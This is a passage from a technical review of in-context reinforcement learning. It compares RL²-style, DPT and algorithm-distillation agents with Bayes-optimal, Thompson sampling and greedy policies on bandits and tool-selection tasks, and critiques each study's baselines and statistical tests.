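Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, developed much the same method independently. Their network had 48 memory units and trained for 20,000 episodes on two-armed bandits with 100 pulls and uniform priors. It had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher regret than the Gittins index. Without the previous reward as an input, it performed at chance.

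The reported result covers only the best networks. The researchers tried 100 random settings of the learning rate and discount factor, chose the five that performed best on 150 test episodes, and reported the average of those five on another 150. Using separate episodes keeps lucky scores in the selection from inflating the reported average, but that average does not show how often training succeeds. The researchers also describe the Gittins index as optimal for finite episodes, which is not generally true. They could have computed an exact optimum for comparison, since backward induction on this problem involves only about 4.6 million states.

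In a second experiment, the payoff rates of the two arms always added up to 1. Networks trained on these bandits learned the correlation, so they did better than networks trained on independent arms when the arms were correlated, and worse when the arms were independent. Their regret was similar to that of the Gittins index, which is optimal only for independent arms, so the similarity does not show that they were near-optimal.

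This experiment does not test exploration, because both arms provide exactly the same information. The first arm pays with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*, so a success on the first is as likely as a failure on the second. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore greedy. When the two rates are known to be 0.25 and 0.75 and only their order is unknown, a random-walk calculation gives this policy a total expected regret of about 1, however long the episode. This policy would have been a more demanding reference than the index.

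A third experiment required the agent to give up reward for information. The agent had five pulls to spread across eleven arms with fixed payouts. One of the first ten arms, the target, paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and its payout revealed the target's position. On the first pull, the eleventh arm had an expected payout of 0.55, compared with 1.4 for any other arm.

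The optimal policy is to pull the informative arm once and then the target four times, which earns an expected 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. Searching among the other ten arms and staying with the target once found earns an expected 11. The trained agent followed the optimal policy.

Thompson sampling with the true prior searched among the ten possible targets instead, because it only pulls an arm that is best in some possible task, and the informative arm is never the best. A greedy policy also avoids the informative arm at first, because that arm has a lower expected payout. The agent's behaviour is therefore strong evidence that training on reward can produce an action chosen for its later benefits. But the evidence is limited to one simple rule that works in every episode, so the network did not need to recalculate the value of information for each new situation.

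### Fourteen tasks with twenty steps

Mikulik and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in 2020, using ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. In the prediction tasks, the agent forecasts the next observation but cannot influence it, so these tasks test Bayesian updating without exploration. The bandits require both Bayesian updating and exploration.

The prediction tasks differ in the type of observation and in the prior:

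- three use coin tosses, with priors Beta(1, 1), Beta(0.5, 0.5) and Beta(1, 5)
- three use a variable with three possible values
- two use waiting times from an exponential distribution
- two use Gaussian observations with an unknown mean

Two of the bandits give rewards of 0 or 1. In one, both arms have a uniform prior. In the other, the priors are Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2), so the first arm has a higher expected reward at the start. The other two bandits have Gaussian rewards, with wide or narrow priors on the arms' means. Every episode lasts 20 steps.

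The agents were LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they store and forget. Prediction agents had 32 units per layer and trained for 10 million steps, while bandit agents had 256 units and trained for 100 million. For each task, Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights and evaluated each on 500 episodes.

They found the trained agents' behaviour "virtually indistinguishable" from that of the optimal agents. The test is demanding for the prediction tasks, because the score compares full probability distributions with an exact reference at every step. It is less demanding for the bandits, because the score compares only rewards and the episodes are short. With two uniform arms, random play earns an expected 10 successes in 20 pulls and an agent that knows the better arm earns 13.3, so all sensible policies score within a narrow range.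 The comparison includes untrained networks but no greedy policy, which would have shown how much of the reward depends on exploration.

The ten runs also converged. At regular points in training, the researchers measured the behavioural distance between every pair of networks and between each network and the optimal agent. They then plotted each policy as a point on a plane so that distances between points approximated the measured ones. The runs followed somewhat different paths early in training, then approached the optimal agent in a similar way. In the bandit plots, the distance was a difference in cumulative regret, so the runs converged in reward but not necessarily in actions.

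The networks learned different parts of the 20-step episode at different times during training. A network can therefore be close to optimal on some steps while still making systematic errors on others.

Mikulik and colleagues then restricted the agents' memory by replacing the LSTM with a feedforward network, which has no memory of its own, and giving it only the last *k* steps as input. Short windows greatly reduced performance. In some tasks, such as those with three-valued observations, a window as long as the episode recovered nearly all of the LSTM's score. In others, performance levelled off below the LSTM's score even with longer windows.

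A calculation for coin tosses shows why a short window is costly. Under a uniform prior, the best estimate of the coin's bias after *n* tosses has an expected squared error of

$$\frac{1}{6(n+2)}.$$

Before the last toss, an agent's error is 0.008 if it remembers all 19 earlier tosses and 0.024 if it remembers only five. Training cannot remove this difference. Some networks fell short even when their window contained the whole episode. They had all the information they needed, so the problem lay in their architecture or training.

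### Choosing which tool to use

Wu and colleagues test in more detail what transformers learn from a reward signal. In their task, one of four possible targets is correct. Six tools give evidence about the target, and each returns one of three results. The prompt gives the prior probability of each target, the probability of each result for each target, the cost of each tool and the remaining budget. During training, an agent can make up to two, three or four calls before it answers. A correct answer earns 1, reduced slightly for every unit of cost, and a wrong answer earns 0.

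All these numbers change from one episode to the next, so the agent must calculate a new solution for each prompt and can't rely on a memorised sequence of tools. Backward induction over the posterior probabilities of the four targets, the remaining calls and the remaining budget gives the exact optimal policy. Unlike pulls in a bandit, the agent's calls produce no reward themselves, so a call helps only by improving the answer.

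The researchers compared the trained agents with several policies that share the same Bayesian belief but use it differently. One is the knowledge gradient, which chooses the call that would most improve the answer if it were the last. Another picks the call that gives the largest reduction in entropy (a measure of uncertainty) relative to its cost. A third fixes its sequence of calls in advance and uses the results only for the final answer. The researchers later added a policy that looks two calls ahead.

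A simplified case shows how the knowledge gradient can go wrong. Suppose the four targets are equally likely and form two pairs, and the agent has two free tool calls. One tool reveals which pair contains the correct target. Each pair also has a specialist tool, which identifies the target if it is in that pair and otherwise gives a random result. A shortcut tool names a target and is right 60% of the time.

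After one call, the shortcut gives a 60% chance of a correct answer and the pair tool gives 50%, so the knowledge gradient calls the shortcut first. After the best second call, its chance of answering correctly is about 73%. The Bayes-optimal policy starts with the pair tool, then calls the right specialist and answers correctly every time. The real task has a similar structure, with a noisy group tool, specialists and weaker shortcuts. On 256 sample tasks, the Bayes-optimal policy had an average return of 0.770, the knowledge gradient 0.716 and the best fixed plan 0.683.

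### Different rewards, different strategies

From 200,000 generated tasks, Wu and colleagues selected 4,096 histories on which the candidate policies disagreed. They also selected 1,024 histories, each from a different task. In each of these, the Bayes-optimal policy and the knowledge gradient had different best actions, and each best action was better than its alternatives by at least 0.02.

They then trained six-layer transformers on several signals, with five runs per signal. Outcome reward is the task's own reward for a correct answer. The one-step process reward instead credits each call only for its own immediate progress, measured by combining confidence in the leading answer with overall certainty. The table gives the agents' average total variation distance from each candidate on the 4,096 histories.

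| Training signal | Bayes-optimal | Two-step lookahead | Knowledge gradient | Entropy reduction | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.043 | 0.081 | 0.182 | 0.249 | 0.286 |
| One-step process reward | 0.219 | 0.174 | 0.047 | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| Outcome-preserving process reward | 0.046 | 0.084 | 0.184 | 0.254 | 0.289 |
| Copying the softened Bayes-optimal policy | 0.018 | 0.075 | 0.214 | 0.267 | 0.301 |

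Agents trained on outcome reward were closest to the Bayes-optimal policy, and agents trained on one-step progress were closest to the knowledge gradient. On the 1,024 histories where the two policies choose different actions, the outcome-trained agents matched the Bayes-optimal policy 88.7% of the time and the knowledge gradient 8.1% of the time. The agents trained on one-step progress matched the Bayes-optimal policy 11.4% of the time and the knowledge gradient 86.5% of the time.

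The difference in return was much smaller. Agents trained on one-step progress had an average return of 0.710, compared with 0.752 for those trained on the outcome-preserving process reward. Return alone would have shown a modest loss, but not that the agents were following a different strategy.

Intermediate rewards do not have to change which actions are best. At every step, the outcome-preserving reward adds to the outcome reward the change in a potential, a quantity that here depends on the agent's confidence, uncertainty and remaining resources. Over an episode these changes cancel except for the starting value, which the agent's actions do not affect, so the best actions stay the same.

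The closest match still depends on which candidates the researchers include. The full Bayes-optimal policy was only 0.038 closer to the outcome-trained agents than two-step lookahead was. The two policies are identical when at most two calls remain, and most episodes are short, so the experiment distinguishes planning from one-step choice much more clearly than it distinguishes full planning from planning two calls ahead.

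### Extending credit to earlier calls

One-step and outcome rewards are two ends of a range. In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues scored each call by how much it raised the probability of the best answer, adjusted for cost, and used a discount γ to set how much credit the call also received for later progress. With γ = 0, a call receives no credit for later progress, so the knowledge gradient is optimal. When γ = 1, it receives full credit, and the gains add up to the final probability of a correct answer minus the starting probability, so the Bayes-optimal policy is best.

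In the simplified example, the chance of a correct answer starts at 0.25. The pair tool raises it by 0.25 and the specialist then adds 0.50. The shortcut raises it by 0.35 and the best second call adds about 0.13. The pair tool is the better first call if

$$0.25+0.50\,\gamma>0.35+0.13\,\gamma,$$

which holds when γ is above about 0.27. Real tasks have different crossing points, so the best policy changes gradually as γ rises. The table covers the 1,024 histories on which the two policies disagree, except for the last column, which gives the average return on complete episodes.

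| Credit discount γ | Histories where the training reward allows a suboptimal action | Agreement with Bayes-optimal | Agreement with knowledge gradient | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 6.9% | 90.5% | 0.711 |
| 0.50 | 836 | 21.0% | 72.1% | 0.725 |
| 0.70 | 482 | 49.0% | 42.4% | 0.737 |
| 0.85 | 164 | 76.7% | 17.5% | 0.744 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 87.8% | 8.8% | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0 | 87.9% | 8.8% | 0.750 |

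The agents' behaviour shifts between 0.50 and 0.70, the same interval in which the training reward begins to favour the Bayes-optimal action on most of these histories. This is good evidence that the reward caused the change, because the architecture, training budget and tasks were the same throughout. At 0.70 and 0.85, two-step lookahead was the closest candidate to the agents' behaviour on the larger set of histories, so the agents passed through an intermediate strategy.

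None of the twelve versions of the one-step reward tested, which put different weights on confidence and on each observation, produced the Bayes-optimal policy. Every version allowed a suboptimal action on at least 37% of the 4,096 histories. Versions with more weight on overall certainty mostly led to behaviour like entropy reduction, and the others to behaviour like the knowledge gradient.

### Similar beliefs but different decisions

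The agents trained on outcome rewards and those trained on one-step rewards carried almost the same information about the target. Wu and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the posterior from each network's internal state. The probe's error was 2.1% of the posterior's normal variation for the outcome-trained agents and 2.4% for the one-step agents. When new evidence arrived, the decoded beliefs changed almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, with errors of 2.8% and 3.1% respectively.

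These small differences cannot explain why the agents chose opposite actions on most of the 1,024 histories. The networks differed in how they used the evidence, which a probe for the posterior does not measure. A network can therefore encode an accurate posterior and still explore in a way that is far from Bayes-optimal.

A more direct test raised the number of remaining calls stated in the prompt from two to four, without changing the evidence or the currently available actions. It used histories in which the extra calls affected the value of acting now. The action probabilities of the Bayes-optimal reference changed by a total variation distance of 0.204, those of the outcome-trained agents by 0.187, and those of the agents trained on one-step progress by only 0.021. Increasing the remaining budget had similar effects, with changes of 0.173, 0.161 and 0.018 in the same order.

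The outcome-trained agents responded to future opportunities by almost the right amount, even though their current knowledge had not changed. This is better evidence of planning than a match in return. They also made use of longer episodes. When the limit rose to six calls, higher than any limit in training, they averaged 2.7 calls, compared with 2.9 for the Bayes-optimal policy, and their return was 0.019 lower. But only 5% of their episodes used more than four calls, so this is a limited test of longer plans.

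Wu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model. They described each task in ordinary text and represented each action by a single letter. After training on outcome reward, the model's distance was 0.131 from the Bayes-optimal policy and 0.191 from the knowledge gradient. After training on one-step progress, the distances were 0.268 and 0.114. New wordings did not change which policy each trained model was closest to. When the researchers attached the tool descriptions to the wrong tools, returns fell sharply and all distances rose to about 0.67 or more, so the models were relying on the content of the descriptions.

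The outcome-trained language model's distance from the Bayes-optimal policy is 0.131, about three times that of the small transformers. Its distance from two-step lookahead is not much larger, at 0.155. The replication supports the effect of the reward signal, but it does not show that the language model computes the full solution. The prompt also gave the model every relevant probability, which an agent using real tools would normally have to estimate.

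### When a greedy objective still produces exploration

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) proposed three conditions under which agents explore without an exploration bonus: tasks must repeat long enough for information to be useful, the agent must remember earlier results, and training must credit actions for later rewards. They then removed each condition in turn.

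The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on data from random actions to predict the value of each action. In the bandit experiments, it chose among three arms whose payoff rates stayed fixed for a random number of episodes, 30 on average, and then changed. Rewards were scaled so that random play scored 0 and an agent that knew the best arm scored 1.

With all three conditions in place, the agent scored 0.704, compared with 0.614 for Thompson sampling and 0.499 for a policy that is usually greedy but sometimes acts at random. With an average of 3 episodes, the agent's score fell to 0.325, and with a single episode the agent was indistinguishable from random play. Shortening the agent's context also lowered its score, to 0.547 with 64 tokens and about zero with 32.

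When training credited each action only with its immediate payoff, and not with rewards from later episodes, the bandit results did not noticeably change. The agent still tried different arms at first and then settled on one. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the transformer produces something like random samples from its estimate of the reward, which would make its choices resemble Thompson sampling. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling and acknowledge that they have no theoretical account of it.

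Greedy behavior is a simpler possible explanation. A value network trained only on immediate reward should learn each arm's mean reward given the context, so its ideal policy is greedy. If the three arms have uniform priors, all three start tied. After a success the greedy agent stays, and after a failure it moves to an untried arm, which now has the higher mean. Its expected reward rises from 0.5 on the first pull to 0.583 on the second and 0.625 on the third. An agent that knew the best arm would average 0.75, so the greedy agent has closed half the gap by the third pull.

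The evidence for pseudo-Thompson sampling does not rule out a greedy policy. The researchers filled the context with different random histories before each trial and found that the agent's early choices varied between trials and later became more consistent. A greedy agent could show the same pattern if small errors in its estimated values broke the initial tie differently in each context, since the variation would shrink as the arms' records diverged. The comparison has no purely greedy baseline. In the experiments by Duan and colleagues, the greedy policy scored well above Thompson sampling with 10 pulls and about the same with 5 or 10 arms and 100 pulls, so outscoring Thompson sampling in a short bandit is not evidence of sophisticated exploration.

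Giving the agent credit for rewards in later episodes raised its score from 0.408 to 0.670 in Frozen Lake, a small gridworld where it had to reach a goal without falling into holes. This gain is expected if useful exploration there requires a sequence of actions whose benefits arrive later, but there is no exact Bayes-optimal score to compare with either result.

An agent that tries several options and then settles on the best one may therefore be planning to gain information, sampling from its belief, or simply leaving arms that give poor rewards. To tell these strategies apart, researchers need tasks in which they lead to different actions. Wang and colleagues' task with an informative arm is one example, because neither a greedy agent nor a posterior sampler would pull that arm first.

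The earlier four-pull example suggests another test, which is to vary the number of pulls left. A Bayes-optimal agent tries the unknown arm first with four pulls left but not with three, while the first choices of a greedy agent and a posterior sampler do not depend on this number. The test would require training on episodes of different lengths, with the number of remaining pulls as an input. An agent trained only on four-pull episodes would almost never reach a state with three pulls left and the unknown arm untried, so its choice there would reveal little about how it plans.

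## Agents trained by imitation: results on bandits

Transformers trained by imitation usually earn about as much reward on bandits as the algorithm that theory predicts they will learn. This is the source algorithm for algorithm distillation (AD) and Thompson sampling for decision-pretrained transformers (DPT). The main studies compare these models with other bandit algorithms rather than with the Bayes-optimal policy, so they show how closely the models match the predicted algorithm but not how far their return falls short of the Bayes-optimal policy's. Statistical tests from October 2026 also showed that trained DPT models depart from posterior sampling in ways that their total reward does not reveal.

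### DPT against standard algorithms

In 2023, Lee and colleagues ran their main bandit experiments with five arms. They drew each arm's mean reward uniformly between 0 and 1 and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the reward from every pull. The transformer was small, with four layers and four attention heads, and its training datasets contained up to 500 pulls.

Over 500 pulls on 200 new bandits, the trained model had about the same regret as UCB and Thompson sampling. The result held at other noise levels, and the model also did well with rewards of 0 or 1, which its training had not included.

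The Thompson sampler in this comparison differed slightly from the policy that DPT should ideally match. Its Gaussian prior had the correct mean and variance but placed about 8% of its probability on mean rewards below 0 or above 1. Sampling from the exact posterior would have given the ideal policy, and this posterior is easy to compute. After *n* pulls of an arm, it is a normal distribution centred on the arm's average reward, with standard deviation 0.3/√*n*, cut off at 0 and 1.

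In an offline test, the model received a fixed dataset and had to choose one arm. It did better than both a rule that picks the arm with the highest average reward in the data and a cautious rule that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and it matched Thompson sampling. Since no later choices could benefit from exploration, the Bayes-optimal choice is the arm with the highest posterior mean. This choice could have been computed exactly from the same truncated normal distributions, but the comparison did not include it.

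The reward an agent loses by matching Thompson sampling depends on the length of the episode, and Duan and colleagues' earlier results on five-armed Bernoulli bandits give an estimate. Thompson sampling achieved 44% of the Gittins index's improvement over random play with 10 pulls, 87% with 100 and 98% with 500. A perfectly trained DPT model should therefore look nearly optimal in a 500-pull test and clearly suboptimal in a 10-pull test.

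### Learning more than the data collector knew

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues used linear bandits with ten arms, each described by two fixed features. They collected the training data with a Thompson sampler that treated the arms as unrelated. The trained DPT model had much lower regret than this sampler and came close to LinUCB, which receives the features as input.

This agrees with their proof for the ideal DPT model. In each task, two unknown numbers determine the mean rewards of all ten arms, so a model can predict the best arm well only if it learns that pulling one arm gives information about the others.

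In the non-compliant datasets, the best arm received extra pulls. A model trained on these datasets behaved like the cautious rule, which favours arms with many pulls, and it did well on new datasets with the same bias.

### AD on bandits

Laskin and colleagues trained AD on UCB histories from bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls. In training, the odd-numbered arms were more rewarding 95% of the time. One test used the same distribution, and another reversed it, so that the even-numbered arms were more rewarding 95% of the time. AD and RL² both learned well on the familiar distribution, but AD did better on the reversed one. A transformer trained only on expert trajectories did poorly in both tests.

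RL²'s weaker result after the switch is not necessarily a fault. Suppose only one arm gives a reward, and pulling an arm once reveals whether it is that arm. An agent that has learned the training prior tries the five odd arms first and needs an average of 3.25 pulls to find the rewarding arm. After the switch, it needs an average of 7.75. An agent that does not use the prior needs 5.5 in both cases. UCB does not use the prior, so a faithful copy of it should lose less when the prior changes and gain less when the prior is right.

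The researchers reported all scores relative to UCB. This scale is suitable for checking whether AD copied its source, but a score equal to UCB's could still be well below the Bayes-optimal return, especially on a prior with such a strong pattern.

Lin and colleagues tested both imitation methods in episodes of 200 pulls, averaging over 500 runs. Their AD model learned from 100,000 LinUCB histories on linear bandits with ten arms and five features. Its regret was slightly higher than LinUCB's and lower than Thompson sampling's. Lin and colleagues suggest that the small gap between AD and LinUCB may come from the transformer's limited capacity.

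A DPT model was trained on five-armed Bernoulli bandits, with half of its data from random play and half from Thompson sampling. It matched Thompson sampling, which is roughly the behavior its training objective targets. Both had higher regret on these bandits than UCB, a simple rule that does not use the prior.

All three studies compared their agents with heuristics. Computing the exact Bayes-optimal policy for five Bernoulli arms and 200 pulls would have been infeasible, because it involves about 4 × 10¹⁶ combinations of success and failure counts. The researchers could have used two arms instead, since an ordinary computer can solve much longer episodes with two arms than with five.

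### Comparison with exact posterior sampling

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, compared transformers with a policy they call the Bayes-optimal decision function. This function is optimal for predicting the best action, not for collecting reward, so its name can mislead. Under the usual loss for choosing between separate arms, it is posterior sampling.

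The transformers came close to this policy but did not match it, and the differences grew with the number of possible tasks. The most informative comparison used a 20-armed bandit with only four possible tasks, few enough to compute the exact posterior. Over 100 pulls, the transformer had lower regret than exact posterior sampling. The difference arose early, when posterior sampling still chose many poor arms.

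Wang and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of a better decision rule. But a model that fitted its training objective perfectly would have the same regret as posterior sampling, so the improvement is also a sign of imperfect fit. Overconfidence can produce such an improvement. In the two-pull example, where one arm gives a reward with a known probability of 0.55 and the other's rate has a uniform prior, Thompson sampling has an expected return of 1.0736. A model that squares Thompson sampling's probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1 more often chooses the arm that is likelier to be better, and its expected return is 1.0850. This makes the gap to the Bayes-optimal return a third smaller, even though the model's prediction loss is worse.

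The comparison does not show how close the transformer's return was to the best possible. With four tasks, the belief consists of four probabilities that add up to 1, so backward induction over a fine grid of beliefs could have approximated the Bayes-optimal policy well.

In Wang and colleagues' other bandit experiment, where the 20 arms had a continuous prior, the transformer had lower regret after 100 pulls than all the standard algorithms. Those algorithms started without knowledge of the task distribution, which the transformer had learned in training. The researchers also point out that the transformer behaved more greedily, which helps in short episodes.

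#### Training on the model's own histories

A DPT model learns from histories that another rule produced, but in use it reads histories it produced itself. Wang and colleagues reduced this mismatch by changing the training data partway through. For the first 50 of 130 rounds, a separate rule chose all the actions in the histories. After that, the current transformer generated two thirds of the histories, and the labels remained the optimal actions.

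Taking some of the later training histories from the transformer itself lowered regret on several problems, including a 20-armed bandit with the original DPT architecture. The proportion mattered little, although performance declined when only 10% of the later histories came from the transformer. With unlimited data and capacity, the change would make no difference, because all compliant sources of histories lead to the same ideal model. The improvement is therefore evidence that ordinary DPT training falls short of this ideal on the histories that matter most in use.

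#### When predicting the best action prevents learning

DPT explores on ordinary bandits because it samples from a distribution over arms. When actions are numbers, such as prices, a model may instead output a single number that minimises squared error. Its ideal output is the average of the possible optimal actions. Wang and colleagues prove that this can stop the agent from ever learning.

For example, a model that sets a seller's prices might face one of two equally likely demand curves. At price *p*, expected sales are either 28 − 7*p* or 18 − 3*p*. Revenue is highest at a price of 2 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the model charges 2.5. At that price, expected sales are 10.5 in both cases. If the noise is also the same, the model can't learn from sales which curve is correct, and it charges 2.5 forever. It loses 1.75 in expected revenue per step under the first curve and 0.75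 under the second.

The researchers did not observe this failure in their trained transformers. They suggest that small errors in the transformers' outputs act as random exploration, which would move the price away from 2.5 and make the two curves distinguishable.

### Adding curiosity to DPT

DPT can also explore too little if its training data are biased. Yang and Chen (2025), in *In-Context Curiosity*, tried to correct this with a bonus during training. They added a second network that estimates each arm's mean reward, and they gave its estimates to the policy as an extra input. The policy's loss is

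$$-\log\pi(a^{*}\mid D)-\lambda\sum_a(\hat\mu_a-\mu_a)^2\,\pi(a\mid D),$$

where *a*\* is the best arm, *D* is the history, μ_a is the true mean reward of arm *a* and μ̂_a is the estimate. The second term rewards the policy for choosing arms whose estimates are wrong, and λ sets its weight.

The bonus changes the ideal end point. For a perfect estimator, the expected squared error is the posterior variance *v_a* of the arm's mean reward. The policy that minimises the loss is then

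$$\pi(a\mid D)=\frac{P(a\mid D)}{\nu-\lambda v_a},$$

where *P*(*a* | *D*) is the posterior probability that arm *a* is best and the constant ν makes the probabilities add up to 1. If all arms are equally uncertain, this is ordinary posterior sampling. Otherwise, the policy shifts towards the uncertain arms.

The shift can be large. If one of two arms is already well known and the other is untried, with a uniform prior and a 30% chance of being the better arm, the policy with λ = 100 pulls the untried arm 92% of the time. Yang and Chen recommend values of λ between 100 and 500. The formula does not include the number of pulls left, so the bonus cannot reproduce the Bayes-optimal policy, which stops exploring when the information is no longer useful.

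The experiments used three-armed Gaussian bandits, with 1,000 test tasks for each noise level. As noise increased, the curious model's regret rose more slowly than DPT's. This advantage was small when the training data had varied noise and a moderate bias towards the best arm, and larger when the data had little noise and a strong bias. At the highest noise levels, the two models' regret converged.

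The strongly biased data explain much of DPT's difficulty. On average, the best arm received about 87% of the pulls and each of the others about 7%, which makes the self-delusion described earlier more likely. The curiosity bonus counteracts this error but does not remove its cause.

These experiments used UCB as the baseline. Yang and Chen acknowledge that curiosity cannot fully close the gap to Bayes-optimal exploration when the training data lack diversity, but they did not measure that gap.

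### Two conditions for a posterior sampler

Similar regret does not establish that a model is a posterior sampler. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, therefore tested the models' action probabilities directly. They define a posterior sampler as a model whose probabilities have the form

$$\pi(a\mid D)=\int K(a\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

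θ is the unknown features of the task, such as the arms' payoff rates, and *p*(θ | *D*) is the posterior after history *D*. The function *K*(*a* | θ) gives the probability of choosing arm *a* if the task is θ, and must not depend on the history. In Thompson sampling, *K* always selects the best arm for θ. The definition concerns only behaviour and allows any prior, so a model can satisfy it without storing a posterior or using the training prior.

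Every posterior sampler must meet two conditions. The first is sufficient-statistic invariance, which requires equal action probabilities after any two histories with the same sufficient statistic. For Bernoulli bandits, and for Gaussian bandits with known noise, this statistic consists of the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm. In the Gaussian case, the likelihood of a history is proportional to

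$$\exp\Big(\sum_a\frac{\mu_aS_a-\tfrac12\mu_a^2N_a}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

as a function of the unknown means μ_a, where *N_a* is the number of pulls, *S_a* is the total reward and σ² is the noise variance. The order and the individual rewards have no further effect on the posterior. For linear bandits, the statistic combines the same counts and totals with the arms' features.

The second condition is the martingale property. A martingale is a sequence whose expected future value always equals its current value. Let *D_n* be a history of *n* pulls, and let the model continue it for *m* more pulls by generating both the actions and the rewards from its own predictions. A posterior sampler must satisfy

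$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a\mid D_{n+m})\mid D_n\big]=\pi(a\mid D_n).$$

This holds because π(*a* | *D*) is the posterior expectation of *K*(*a* | θ), and an agent cannot expect its own estimate to move in a particular direction. In the two-pull example, Thompson sampling chooses the unknown arm with probability 0.45. That probability rises to 0.6975 after a success on that arm and falls to 0.2025 after a failure. The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 0.45.

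### The tests and their results

Chen and colleagues tested the first condition by changing histories without changing the sufficient statistic. They did this in two ways. They sorted the pulls from lowest reward to highest, or they replaced each reward with its arm's average plus random noise that summed to zero for each arm. For example, rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 from one arm might become −0.1, 0.6 and 1.0, which have the same total. On Bernoulli bandits they used only sorting, because the rewards must remain 0 or 1.

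For each test, they drew 5,000 tasks with one history each and recorded how the change affected the probability of every arm. They used Hotelling's test, a version of the *t*-test for several quantities at once, to check at the 5% significance level whether the average effect was zero for all arms.

The second condition requires a model that can predict rewards. DPT cannot, so Chen and colleagues built two variants. DPT′ predicts the best arm and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in histories from Thompson sampling, which makes it similar to AD with an added reward prediction. For each martingale test, Chen and colleagues generated 5,000 continuations of one fixed history.

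The bandits had five Gaussian arms, five Bernoulli arms or ten linear arms, with histories of up to 500 pulls, or 200 for the linear bandits. Some histories came from a fixed data-collection policy and others from the model itself. The researchers also built versions of DPT and DPT′ that ignore the order of the history, and tested them on the Gaussian bandits.

| Model | Invariance tests rejected | Martingale tests rejected |
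|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | Not possible |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |
| DPT, order ignored | 12 of 12 with replaced rewards | Not possible |
| DPT′, order ignored | 12 of 12 with replaced rewards | 30 of 30 |

Most *p*-values were extremely small, many below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The two exceptions for GDPT were on Bernoulli bandits, with *p*-values of 0.099 and 0.094. The models that ignore order could not be affected by sorting but still failed every other test, so sensitivity to order is not the main cause of the violations.

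Even on Gaussian bandits, where GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, its action probabilities differed measurably from Thompson sampling's.

### How much the rejections show

The results are strong evidence that these trained models are not exact posterior samplers on every history, but they do not show that the models deviate by much. For example, if a change to the history raised an arm's probability by an average of only 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across tasks, the *p*-value with 5,000 tasks would be about 10⁻¹².

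The *p*-values allow a rough calculation of the average shift relative to its variation between tasks. In the DPT tests, the shift ranges from about 0.08 standard deviations for the weakest result to more than 0.5 for the strongest. But converting these figures into probabilities requires the standard deviations, which the tables do not include. The average total variation distance between a model's outputs before and after the change would be easier to interpret.

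The invariance test can also miss a model's sensitivity to the order of rewards on Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits. All five arms have the same prior, and the changes to the histories treat them alike. A model that also treated them alike would give each arm an average probability of one fifth before and after the change, so it would pass the test however strongly its individual choices depended on the order of the rewards. The rejections on these bandits therefore show that preferences for particular arm numbers shifted, but they do not measure sensitivity to order or to individual rewards. The linear bandits do not have this problem because their arms have different features.

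Another concern is that the test inputs are unlike the training data. The replacement noise is uniform between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation is about 0.58, almost twice the 0.3 used in training. The probability that 500 ordinary rewards would show this much scatter is roughly 10⁻¹⁵⁰. A true posterior sampler with known noise would still ignore the extra scatter, so this is a real failure, but it may not predict how the model behaves on the histories it encounters in use. Fully sorted histories are similarly rare.

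The sorting results may not carry over to the original DPT either. Lee and colleagues left out position encodings, which tell a transformer where each item is in a sequence, and shuffled the datasets in their basic bandit experiments. Chen and colleagues used learned position encodings, but their order-ignoring models are closer to the original design in this respect. For those models, the replacement test is more relevant than the sorting test.

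The martingale results for DPT′ have a more basic problem. DPT′ learns to predict rewards for the best arm, but its continuations use that prediction for whichever arm it samples. In the two-pull example, the unknown arm's payoff rate averages 0.5 across all tasks but 0.775 in the tasks where that arm is best. If DPT′ generates rewards at the higher rate after sampling the arm, its probability of choosing the arm rises from 0.45 to an expected 0.51 on the next pull, so even a perfectly trained DPT′ would fail the test.

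GDPT learns from the rewards that followed each action, so it does not have this mismatch. Its failures are better evidence against posterior sampling, but each result concerns a single starting history. The continuations are also up to 450 pulls long, and small errors in the predicted rewards can accumulate. A failure may therefore come from the reward predictions even if the action probabilities are accurate.

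### Why a Bayes-optimal agent fails the martingale test

The martingale condition applies to posterior samplers but not to agents that plan ahead. In the two-pull example, the Bayes-optimal policy's probability of choosing the unknown arm falls from 1 on the first pull to an average of 0.5 on the second, while Thompson sampling's stays at 0.45.

The definition of a posterior sampler leads to the same conclusion. If a posterior sampler chooses an arm with probability 1 at the start, then *K* must select that arm in almost every task the prior allows, so no later evidence could make the sampler switch. A policy that tries an arm to learn about it and drops it after a bad result therefore cannot be a posterior sampler.

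| Policy | Same statistic gives same probabilities | Martingale |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Yes | Yes |
| Bayes-optimal | Yes, if it breaks ties consistently | Generally no |
| Greedy on the posterior mean | Yes, if it breaks ties consistently | Generally no |
| UCB | Yes, if it breaks ties consistently | Generally no |

An agent that fails the invariance test therefore departs from all four policies. The martingale test is different, because an agent can fail it and still explore better than Thompson sampling. An agent trained on reward should fail the martingale test if training succeeds. In small bandits, researchers could run the martingale test without a reward-predicting model by drawing the next reward from the exact posterior. On the two-pull problem, the expected change in the probability of choosing the unknown arm would be zero for an ideal DPT model and −0.5 for an ideal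 RL² agent.

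## Gridworlds: searching for a hidden goal

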